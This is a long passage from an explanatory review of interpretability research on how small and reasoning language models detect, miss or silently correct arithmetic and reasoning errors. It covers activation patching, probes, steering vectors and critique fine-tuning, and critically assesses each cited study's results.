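For each token of text, such as a word or a digit, a language model computes a long list of numbers called the token's *activations*. It updates this list in a series of *layers*, usually a few dozen. The layers contain *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head's attention score measures how much information it takes from a given token.

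Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and only from lower layers to higher ones. The activations at an equals sign therefore don't depend on the number that follows it, and a head in layer 12 can't use anything the model computes in layer 22.

*Activation patching* tests which parts of the network affect its output. It takes three runs:

1. The researchers run the model on one text and save the activations of the part they want to test.
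2. They run it on a slightly different text, for which it gives a different output.
3. They run it on the second text again, but replace that part's activations with the saved ones.

If the third output moves towards the first, the part carries information that affects the output.

### Errors that models catch once but miss when repeated

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model read a one-step word problem and a worked solution. For example, if the problem is that Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more, the solution is that she has 5 + 8 = 13 apples, so the final answer is 13. The model then had to complete a sentence about the reasoning with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

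The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the final answer, or in both. When both are wrong, the solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples. A model got credit only if it rejected the flawed solution and accepted the correct version. A model that guessed at random would earn credit 25% of the time, and one that accepted every solution would never earn it.

| Model | Error in equation only | Error in final answer only | Same error in both |
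|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The mathematics model was nearly perfect on single errors but did worst on repeated ones. Repeating the 16 from 5 + 8 = 16 shouldn't make the error harder to catch, because the equation is wrong whatever comes after it.

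When the text stopped at the equals sign, as in "5 + 8 =", all the models predicted the right result in 100% of cases. The activations at the equals sign don't depend on later text, so they are the same when the solution continues with the wrong result, 16.

### Heads that compare digits

To find out how the models detect errors, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster approximation of activation patching. The connections that mattered most were largely in the middle layers, at the token for the final answer. Some of the attention heads there, which the researchers call *consistency heads*, responded to whether the digits of the final answer matched those of the equation's result. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, one head in layer 12 had high attention scores between the second digits of the two numbers when those digits were the same, but not when one was 3 and the other 6.

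A check that only compares the two numbers would give these verdicts:

| Equation | Final answer | Do the numbers match? | Verdict from matching | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 13 | Yes | Valid | Valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 | No | Invalid | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 | No | Invalid | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 | Yes | Valid | Invalid |

The check catches an error in either place without adding 5 and 8, but it passes the same error in both.

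The team then tested whether these heads affect the verdict. While a model read a solution with a repeated error, they replaced the attention scores of two to six consistency heads with scores from a solution whose numbers didn't match. All four models then caught many more of the errors. However, the team also multiplied the copied scores by 3.1 to 3.4, so the experiment shows that the heads can change the verdict, but not how much they influence it at normal strength.

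This direct test matters because the search for important connections used only solutions that the models had judged correctly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that connections that explain a model's successes may not explain its errors. They tested four sets of connections, found by different methods, on one task in which GPT-2 small had to choose between two names. When they replaced the rest of the network's contributions with averages, the four sets reproduced 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its wrong ones.

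### The right result comes after the check

Bertolazzi and colleagues also used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular property from a model's activations, to find the layers in which the right result becomes available. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they could read the right result only from the higher layers. The consistency heads they patched are in layers 12 and 13 of 28, so the model compares the digits before it has fully computed the sum.

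The team tried to close this gap by copying information from a high layer to a low one. With 5 + 8 = 16, the intervention works like this:

1. At the 1 of 16, the model is predicting the next digit, which should be 3.
2. The researchers take the activations at this token from layer 22, where the right result is available.
3. They add these to the activations of the next token, the 6, in layer 1.
4. The middle layers now have information about the right result when they carry out the check.

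In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy on repeated errors from 12% to roughly 93%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not drop markedly. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini also improved a lot, but Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly.

This is good evidence that the smaller Qwen models miss repeated errors because they don't use a result they have computed. It would be stronger with a control that added activations from an unrelated sum. The order of the layers also can't be the whole explanation, because the last few layers could still compare the computed result with the number in the text. The models don't all fit the pattern neatly, either. Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B both have some information about the result in their middle layers, but Phi-3-Mini did best on repeated errors and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worst.

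The order of the layers may help explain why Zhou's critic accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer than when it was only told to recompute it. Once a model has written 13, the number is part of the text, so it is available from the lowest layer up. Zhou didn't examine the critic's activations, so this explanation is a conjecture.

### Right values behind wrong outputs

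A model's activations can also contain information about the correct result when the model gets a sum wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 800 additions of three-digit numbers. They trained probes on the activations at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the model's output and of the correct result. In the highest layers, the best probes were about 92% accurate for the output and over 90% accurate for the correct result. The model was wrong about half the time, so a probe that detected only its output would have given the correct digit in only about half the cases.

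A mismatch between the two readings indicates an error. Detectors that use this mismatch, or that are trained directly to predict errors, were mostly over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

A probe might find the correct digit by doing the addition itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers being added. Those probes were already 88–100% accurate in layer 5, but no probe could read the sum reliably until much higher layers. The sum probes therefore seem to rely on something the model has computed. The researchers suggest that this is partial, noisy information about the right answer rather than a clean copy of it, and that the probe refines it.

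The detectors also worked on word problems that require only addition. Gemma wrote each step of its solution as an equation, and detectors trained only on bare sums predicted which steps were wrong with about 85% accuracy. One detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. When told that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked to redo it, Gemma fixed only 21 of the 178 wrong steps, though it left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

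In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how right and wrong values can coexist. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. Each digit of the result depends on the sum of its column and the carry from the columns to the right. Most errors were off by one, which suggests a wrong carry. Probes could read the last digit of the column's sum, excluding the carry, with 98.6% accuracy.

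Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. Suppose the columns to the right add up to 0.98 of a unit in the current column, so the carry should be 0. If noise raises the estimate to 1.03, the model carries 1 and writes a digit that is one too high. The same noise would not change the carry if the true quantity were 1.5. Consistent with this, errors were most common when the true quantity was close to a whole number.

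The model got 86.3% of the digits right. Combining the column sum read by a probe with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time. So in this task, the model often computes the right column sum even when it outputs the wrong digit.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, counted how often a wrong output hides a right value. They trained a probe for each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and checked whether any of them could read the right result when the model's answer was wrong:

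| Operation | Model's accuracy | Wrong outputs with the right value in some layer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | No errors to examine |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% |

These figures are rough. Counting a success in any layer gives the probes many chances to be right. But the probes missed the right value in 26.1% of the multiplications that the model got right, so they may also have missed it in some that the model got wrong. The subtraction figure is based on an error rate of only 2 in 1,000.

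Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors across three models by pushing the activations towards a pattern that represents the right answer. But they supplied that answer themselves, so this doesn't show that the model already had it. In a better test, they removed a single layer in which right values tended to disappear. All three removals tested on division reduced errors, by 27% to 64%, but only one of the three tested on multiplication did, by 26%.

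In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had a model solve grade-school word problems with a chain of thought, then copied the activations of single tokens into a run in which it had to answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 8.7% of the problems directly, but for 99.5% of them at least one copied activation led to the right answer, sometimes even when the chain of thought had failed.

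That figure is the best result from a search over every token in the chain of thought and about half of the layers. When random numbers of the same overall size replaced the successful activations, 20.7% of the patches still worked. The copied activations may also have prompted the model to reason rather than given it a solution. Patches led to the right answer 62.5% of the time when the model wrote out full reasoning afterwards, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer. Activations from early in the chain of thought, before most of the calculation, worked best.

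### Reasoning models and harder problems

No one seems to have replicated *The Validation Gap* on larger models or reasoning models. It tested models on adding two one-digit numbers, and the models gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. Harder problems also contain errors that correct arithmetic wouldn't expose. In the cyclist's solution, (15 + 10) ÷ 2 is 12.5, so a critic that recomputed step 3 correctly would still accept it.

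The closest study of reasoning models is *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and asked to reach 28, the model tries one combination after another, marking each as a failure until it reaches 40 × 14 ÷ 20 = 28, which it marks as working.

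Lee and colleagues found 33 attention heads that attend to the target when the model reaches a correct solution. Disabling just three of them almost always stopped the model from recognizing correct solutions, so it kept searching. Like the consistency heads, these heads help compare numbers in the text. This check is sensible in this puzzle because the model has already written out the result of each attempt, but it would not catch a miscalculation that happened to give the target.

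Disabling hundreds of such heads in a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, usually made it mark a correct solution as wrong at first, but it then corrected itself. This suggests that the model has other ways to check a result, which the paper does not identify.

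## Error signals in a model's activations that it does not put into words

A sum has one right value, so researchers know what to look for in a model's activations. Longer solutions can go wrong in many ways, as when the cyclist's solution averages two speeds. Researchers therefore train probes to distinguish wrong chains of thought from correct ones, and compare the probes' scores with what the model writes. These comparisons can test Saunders and colleagues' suspicion that models detect flaws they don't mention in their critiques.

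### What a probe can and can't show

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained their probes like this:

1. A model writes a chain of thought for each of 100 competition problems from MATH.
2. The researchers label each chain as wrong or correct according to its final answer.
3. They save the activations at the chain's last token, separately for each layer.
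4. For each layer, they fit a formula that turns the activations into a probability that the chain is wrong.
5. They keep the layer whose formula works best on chains left out of the fitting.

The formula is

probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

If such a probe has a high AUROC, the activations contain information that correlates with errors and that a weighted sum can extract. That information may be about something other than the errors, such as the problem's difficulty. Suppose half of the problems are hard and half are easy, and a model gets 80% of the hard ones and 20% of the easy ones wrong. A probe that detects only whether a problem is hard scores a random wrong chain above a random correct one 64% of the time and gives them equal scores 32%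 of the time. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. But the probe can't distinguish a wrong attempt from a correct attempt at the same problem.

A probe may also detect whether the model will accept an answer rather than whether the answer is right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe learned to predict whether a model would confirm its own answer, using activations from before the model was asked to verify it. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the later verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

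Finally, a probe can't show that the model uses the information. The probe's weights come from the researchers' labels, and the model may never combine its activations in that way. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations, as in activation patching.

### A strong signal that didn't improve answers

For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. When they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave wrong chains an average of 4.55 and correct ones 4.87. Although these averages are close, the ratings still rank chains better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.67. Sampling five solutions and checking whether they agree reaches 0.82.

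In one example, the model must find how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly computes 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. It rates its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe's estimated probability of an error is 0.93.

The 0.95 is well above most of the paper's other results on new problems. Four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85, with the 0.85 coming from a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-3B on full chains from a set of 89 problems. With samples this small, it is hard to say how strong the signal is.

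A probe that read only the first step of the chain already reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words in that step. Yuan and colleagues see this as evidence that the model conceals what it has detected. But the first step often contains no error yet, as in the milk problem, so the probe may be predicting that the model will fail on this kind of problem.

The team then tried to improve the model's answers with the signal in four ways. One was to steer the model away from errors by subtracting part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights:

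h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53% to 56% at best, and the strongest setting lowered it to 47%. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 60% to 64% at the strongest setting.

They also let the probe choose among 12 attempts at each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| How the answer is chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
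|---|---|---|
| At random | 56 | 72 |
| Lowest probability of error according to the probe | 62 | 70 |
| Most common answer | 75 | 75 |
| Perfect choice | 88 | 91 |

Retrying every problem lowered both models' accuracy by three percentage points. Retrying only the wrong answers, which requires knowing the correct ones, raised it by one point. In the last experiment, the team patched activations from a correct chain into a new attempt at the same problem. Replacing the activations outright cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the two sets equally cut it to zero.

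Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reveals errors but can't correct them. The experiments support the narrower claim that these four methods don't work well. Using the probe to choose among attempts tests only whether it can rank attempts at the same problem, not whether the model uses the signal. A probe that ranked them with an AUROC of 0.95 should have chosen almost as well as a perfect selector. The actual probe's poor results suggest that much of its success at detecting errors comes from recognizing problems the model tends to fail. It does seem to detect something about individual attempts, because it gave wrong attempts higher scores than correct ones at the same problem (0.48 against 0.28 on average for Qwen2.5-3B). But that comparison used only 18 problems, and for Qwen2.5-14B the difference was only 0.05.

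The retries mainly show that the models are bad at fixing errors. Even with perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong, retrying gained only one point. Gemma likewise repaired few of the steps that Sun and colleagues had flagged. The patching may have broken the models, since activations from one text don't fit another. When the researchers instead subtracted the error direction in this experiment, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 33% to 47%. All of its reported rates are close to multiples of 1/15, which suggests a sample of 15 problems, so the improvement may amount to two more correct answers.

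### Planted errors that disappear from the final answer

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied errors they planted in models' chains of thought. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before a separate final answer, which usually includes a short worked solution. The team had GPT-5 write the opening of a chain and stop right after an arithmetic error. Four reasoning models, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then continued it as if it were their own.

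In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error is 3 + 4 = 6. The model continues with 16 − 6 = 10 and concludes that Janet earns $20. In its final answer, however, it writes 3 + 4 = 7, then 16 − 7 = 9, and gives the correct $18 without ever mentioning the change.

The DeepSeek-R1 models recovered silently on 55–78% of the grade-school problems from GSM8K and corrected the error within the chain on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the chain on 42.7% and recovered silently on another 20.1%.

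Phan and colleagues considered two ways a model could get the right answer without detecting the error. It could have memorized the answers to these public problems, so the team had GPT-5 rewrite them with new numbers and settings. The DeepSeek-R1 models still recovered on 69–72% of the rewritten problems. A model could also ignore the chain and solve the problem again, so the team removed the question, leaving only the flawed chain. These models recovered on 41–67% of the problems. When the final answer had to begin with "Based on my thinking above", they recovered on 32–63%.

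These tests make memorization unlikely, but the model could still be solving the problem again. The flawed chain restates the quantities, so a model that can't see the question can still read that Janet eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4, and add them correctly without noticing that the chain says 6. When the team ended the chain right after the planted error, the DeepSeek-R1 models recovered on 67–80% of the problems and Qwen3-4B on 81%. This is consistent with the models redoing the sum, as is the finding by Bertolazzi and colleagues that small models compute the right sum even when they approve a wrong one.

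Models rarely recover from their own errors. A wrong chain was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of GSM8K problems and 0.4% of MATH problems, but these are shares of all problems, and most chains had no error. Of the GSM8K chains that ended wrong, roughly 5% to 11% were followed by a right answer, still far below the rates for planted errors. Models probably recover from planted errors more often because GPT-5 mostly planted them in problems the models can solve, so redoing the work helps. When a model makes an error itself, redoing the work tends to repeat it.

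### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for the recovery in the models' activations. They ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and compared runs in which both final answers were correct. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer and computed

v = average over questions of (h with planted error − h without)

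This method is called a difference of means, and they call the resulting vector v the *critique vector*. To see what it represents, they checked which words it would make more likely if it were used as the last layer's activations. Words such as "Nope", "wrongly", "Wait" and "however" ranked near the top.

Adding the vector to the activations while a model works steers it:

h′ = h + αv

Some tests used solutions that other models had written. On ProcessBench, all four models located about five percentage points more of the errors when steered with α = 1, and their combined scores for flawed and correct solutions rose by about 2 points. With α = −1, the scores fell by 2 to 5 points. On the PaLM 2 puzzle solutions that Tyen and colleagues had collected, steering raised the scores by 1 to 7 points, and reversing it lowered them. As a control, the team steered with the vector the models use to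 represent the input word "wrong" and found no consistent effect.

The steering result is better evidence than a probe could give, because changing the activations changed the critiques. But the vector could make critics stricter in general rather than represent error detection specifically. That would also improve the combined score if they were too lenient before. Qwen3-4B did accept slightly fewer correct solutions after steering.

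The vector may also partly represent the presence of an error in the chain. A probe trained on the same two kinds of run classified 98–100% of new recovered runs as recovered, but it also gave this label to 64–68% of the runs in which the model had failed to recover. If the probe detected only recovery, it should have given the label to almost none of these unrecovered runs, because its other option was a normal run without a planted error. Phan and colleagues, however, consider the 64–68% close to the 50% expected by chance. A new probe that compared only recovered and unrecovered runs had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. But the final answers in these two groups also contain different calculations, so the text alone might have been enough to distinguish them.

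### A stronger comparison with the text

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, ran a much larger test of probes on natural errors. They used 144,000 chains from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on hard mathematics problems. Before evaluating the probes, they decided that a probe had to beat the best method that didn't use activations by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information in the activations.

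Their main probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The features include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and sentence length. The probe's lead is statistically reliable but below the threshold. After the researchers removed the effects of chain length, problem difficulty and three similar factors from the probe's scores, its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

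They also asked whether probes can find the step at which a chain fails. To define this step, they restarted the model from many points in each wrong chain and recorded how often it reached the right answer. The failing step is the first one from which the success rate stays at 10% or less. It needn't be the first wrong step, because a model can make a mistake and later correct it.

Failing steps tend to come late in the chain, so a rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length locates them fairly well. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the failing one in 46.9% of cases, compared with 46.3% for a probe trained for the task. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five probes beat it by 2.6 points, but only with one of the two training settings.

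These results don't prove that the activations lack the information. The researchers estimated success rates from only 8 or 16 restarts per point, so some of the failing steps are probably mislabelled. For about half of the chains, the activations used for the last step also came from an earlier step. The averaged probes sometimes beat the rule, which suggests that they use information besides length.

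The main probe was also least reliable where a critic would be most useful, on promising attempts that a particular step had ruined. With the 8B model, it gave 81% of these wrong chains a better than even chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the wrong chains from which the model could still have reached the right answer until the end. Another probe, trained partly on the success rates, ranked the two groups in the opposite order from the same activations. How researchers train the probe therefore affects what the activations seem to reveal.

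### Why the findings differ

| | Yuan and colleagues | Phan and colleagues | Subhnil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Natural | Planted arithmetic errors | Natural |
| Main result | Probe detects wrong chains, AUROC 0.95 | Steering improves error detection | Probe detects wrong chains, AUROC 0.81 |
| Comparison | Words in the first step, 0.59 | Steering with the word "wrong", no consistent effect | Features of the whole text, 0.77–0.78 |
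| Weak point | Small samples | Recovery may be recalculation | Noisy labels for the failing step |

The large gap between activations and text that Yuan and colleagues report depends on a weak text classifier. It counts words in the first step, so it can't detect an error such as giving a week 30 days instead of 7. The eleven features that Subhnil and colleagues used don't check the mathematics either, but they cover the whole chain. Their models also write long chains full of checking and backtracking, which give the text classifier more evidence, whereas the chains from Qwen2.5-3B contained almost no expressions of doubt.

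Problem difficulty probably inflates many probe results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that pass text through the same layers several times. Once the comparison included question difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) found that probes could predict which programs would pass their tests even on an unfamiliar benchmark, but largely by recognizing problems the model tends to fail. These probes were poor at ranking programs for the same problem.

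Planting errors controls for problem difficulty, because researchers can compare the same problem with and without an error. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), models worked through arithmetic problems over several turns, and the researchers replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Probes detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models and settings tested, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

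### Models that judge finished solutions

Apart from the steering tests on ProcessBench and the PaLM 2 puzzles, the three main studies examine a model's activations during its own reasoning. Those activations may reflect the model's uncertainty as it wrote, which a critic of someone else's solution can't observe. A critic also has to respond to a solution it didn't choose. Evidence from critics is therefore more relevant to the gap between solving and critiquing.

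In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest had a single change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, accepted every conclusion, but a probe of its activations distinguished valid from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

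Most of this information was already in the model's output probabilities. Before a model answers, it gives "yes" and "no" a score each, then answers with the higher-scoring word. The difference between the two scores distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, without any probe. Suppose the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by 5 for a typical valid conclusion and by 3 for a typical invalid one. The model says "yes" both times, but requiring a difference of at least 4 would separate them. Setting such a threshold raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 4B and 8B versions, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the score difference.

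A critic that accepts every solution may therefore still give correct ones higher scores, and its verdicts alone can't show this. This might also explain why *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found strong signals for evaluating text in the activations of small models whose written judgments were poor. It doesn't fit every case, though. Villuri and colleagues also asked Qwen3-0.6B to verify the end point of a path on a grid. For paths of four to six moves, neither the probe (0.58) nor the score difference (0.54) did much better than chance, so the model seems not to have worked out the end point at all.

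Part of the signal for logical conclusions also came from plausibility, since a probe given only the conclusion still reached 0.82. When the invalid version only swapped who did what to whom, that probe fell to 0.59, while a probe also given the premises reached 0.92. So the model does combine the conclusion with the premises, at least when plausibility does little to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

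These are single conclusions, not worked solutions. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, come closer to the problem of the cyclist's solution. Their critics write one paragraph about each step of a solution, with a blank line between paragraphs. The researchers suspected that a critic's activations at the blank line already lean towards accepting or rejecting the next step, before it writes any reasons. They tested this as follows:

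1. A critic writes 16 critiques of each flawed solution.
2. The researchers keep the solutions whose error it sometimes locates and sometimes misses completely.
3. They collect the activations at the blank line just before the paragraph about the wrong step.
4. They subtract the average activations before wrongful acceptances from the average before correct rejections.

Both groups of critiques concern the same solutions, so problem difficulty can't explain the difference between them, and the resulting vector should represent strictness. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, adding the vector at every blank line made Qwen3-8B accept up to a third fewer flawed solutions. In one case, the critic without steering accepted that (x − 16 + 100) − 25 equals x + 44. With steering, it calculated x + 59 and rejected the step, so it had been able to do the calculation.

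Steering every critique in this way also makes the critic reject more correct solutions. The team added a probe that estimates whether the solution is correct from the activations for the problem and solution, before the critic writes anything. The system then makes the critic stricter if the solution is probably flawed and more lenient if it is probably correct. It does not steer at blank lines where the activations already point in the desired direction. On ProcessBench, this raised Qwen3-8B's harmonic mean from 69.9 to 72.3, which is about the same as a majority vote over four critiques but takes a quarter of the computation. On Hard2Verify, it raised the score of a critic specially trained for such tasks from 41.5 to 51.1.

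This suggests that a critic's activations can contain usable information about a solution that its critique doesn't reflect. But the critic may not have detected the error, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled solutions and may have picked up signs of a flawed solution that the critic never uses to judge it. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the text would help settle this, and so would testing the probe on a correct and a flawed solution to the same problem.

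Campos and colleagues tested whether a model's activations can be used to detect its wrong verdicts. Qwen3-Coder-30B gave one-word verdicts on programs it had written earlier, and the researchers compared probes on its activations with the probability it assigned to each verdict. Their best probe beat that probability by 0.11 AUROC on familiar material and by 0.09 when they trained it on one programming language and tested on another. The advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss-20b, and no method reliably predicted wrong verdicts on a new benchmark.

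## What training in one ability does for the other

Strong solvers tend to be strong critics, but comparing models can't show whether improving one ability improves the other, because strong models also differ from weak ones in size and training data. Training a model on one task and then testing it on the other comes closer to an answer.

### Learning from critiques

Models often learn to solve problems by imitation: they read a problem x and learn to reproduce a given solution y. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, changed what the model has to reproduce. Their model reads a problem together with a candidate solution, and learns to write a teacher's critique c of that solution. In terms of probabilities,

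imitation raises P(y | x)

critique fine-tuning raises P(c | x, y)

At test time, the model receives only a problem and solves it, without writing a critique.

The training set has 50,000 questions, about two-thirds of them mathematical, with web answers of mixed quality. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged about 56% of the answers correct. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to imitate either web answers GPT-4o had approved or answers GPT-4o wrote. The table shows average scores on six mathematics test sets.

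| Model | Before this training | Imitating approved answers | Imitating GPT-4o's answers | Learning GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat the better kind of imitation training by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about two-fifths of the advantage came from the Minerva test set, where the model scored 42.3 after training on critiques and 25.7 after training on GPT-4o's answers. On grade-school problems, the two scores differed by less than a point.

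Imitation is also a weak baseline for Qwen2.5-7B, which solved slightly fewer problems after imitating GPT-4o than before. Imitation may replace a model's way of writing solutions with one that suits it less well, while critique training mostly leaves the model's way unchanged. If so, part of critique training's advantage would come from avoiding the harm that imitation does.

### Is it just distillation?

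Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called *distillation*. A critique from GPT-4o usually contains correct reasoning, so a model trained on it might learn from that reasoning rather than from the criticism. A good critique of the cyclist's solution would include both the error, which is that step 3 wrongly averages the two speeds, and the correct reasoning, which is that she rode 60 km in 5 hours, so the answer is 6 hours and 15 minutes. A model that learns to write this critique also learns to solve the problem.

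Three of the paper's comparisons bear on this objection, all with Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's solutions | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques, only those about as long as solutions | 55.2 |
| Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 |

Training on GPT-4o's critiques works better than training on its solutions, which suggests that access to its reasoning isn't all that matters. The advantage isn't mainly due to length. Even training on the weaker teacher's critiques worked slightly better than training on the stronger teacher's solutions.

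These results count against the simplest form of the objection, but the critiques in every comparison still contain correct reasoning. Critiques may teach solving better simply because they show a right step next to the wrong one it replaces. Testing the effect of criticism alone would require critiques that identify the wrong step without fixing it.

The critiques don't have to be very accurate. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of them and found mistakes in about 20%. In one, GPT-4o approved a solution that incorrectly simplifies the roots of a quadratic equation.

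The trained model was not tested on a critique benchmark, so it is unclear whether it became a better critic. When it critiqued its own solutions and tried again if it found an error, its score on MATH fell from 78.8% to 77.9% at best, under the same sampling setting. On a problem about how many bowl-and-glass pairs can be made from four bowls and four glasses, it approved a solution that gave 1 and rejected another that gave the correct answer, 16. Learning from critiques can evidently make a model better at solving problems without making it a reliable critic.

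### Six hundred critiques of one problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, reduced the training material to a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. Ten open models wrote ten solutions each, and seven stronger models critiqued all 100. After filtering, 600 critiques remained. The table compares training on these critiques with imitating 600 correct solutions by the same seven models, and with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for solving the one problem. The scores are averages over six mathematics test sets.

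| Model | Before this training | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning | Learning critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | not reported | 36.0 |

A model can't learn much new mathematics from one problem about wind, so the training must mostly bring out abilities the model already has, as the paper's title suggests. Reinforcement learning on the same problem, without any critiques, brings out about as much in the two Qwen2.5-Math models.

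The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because another team's more careful evaluation scored the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 32.2, which reduces the gain from 15 points to 10. The paper also cites work in which even random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math models much better at mathematics, but not Llama models. Llama's gain, though far smaller at 4.2 points, is therefore useful evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

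The distillation objection is stronger here than in the first study, because the teachers were instructed to supply a correct solution whenever the candidate was wrong. Imitating correct solutions made every model worse, but 600 solutions to the same problem are repetitive and encourage memorization. Variety seems to matter, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.2 after training on critiques of solutions by ten different models, compared with 37.6 and 38.7 when one model had written all 100 solutions.

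The paper's example of a training critique is wrong. The wind speed in the problem is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7 miles per hour, but the candidate solution gives 12. The critique accepts this answer after checking it with a miscalculation, that 1,728 × 4 ÷ 256 is 32, when it is 27. If many of the critiques had such mistakes, accurate judgment could hardly explain the improvement, but one example doesn't show how common they are.

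### When short critiques do harm

All these models wrote fairly short solutions before the training. With strong reasoning models, Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results.

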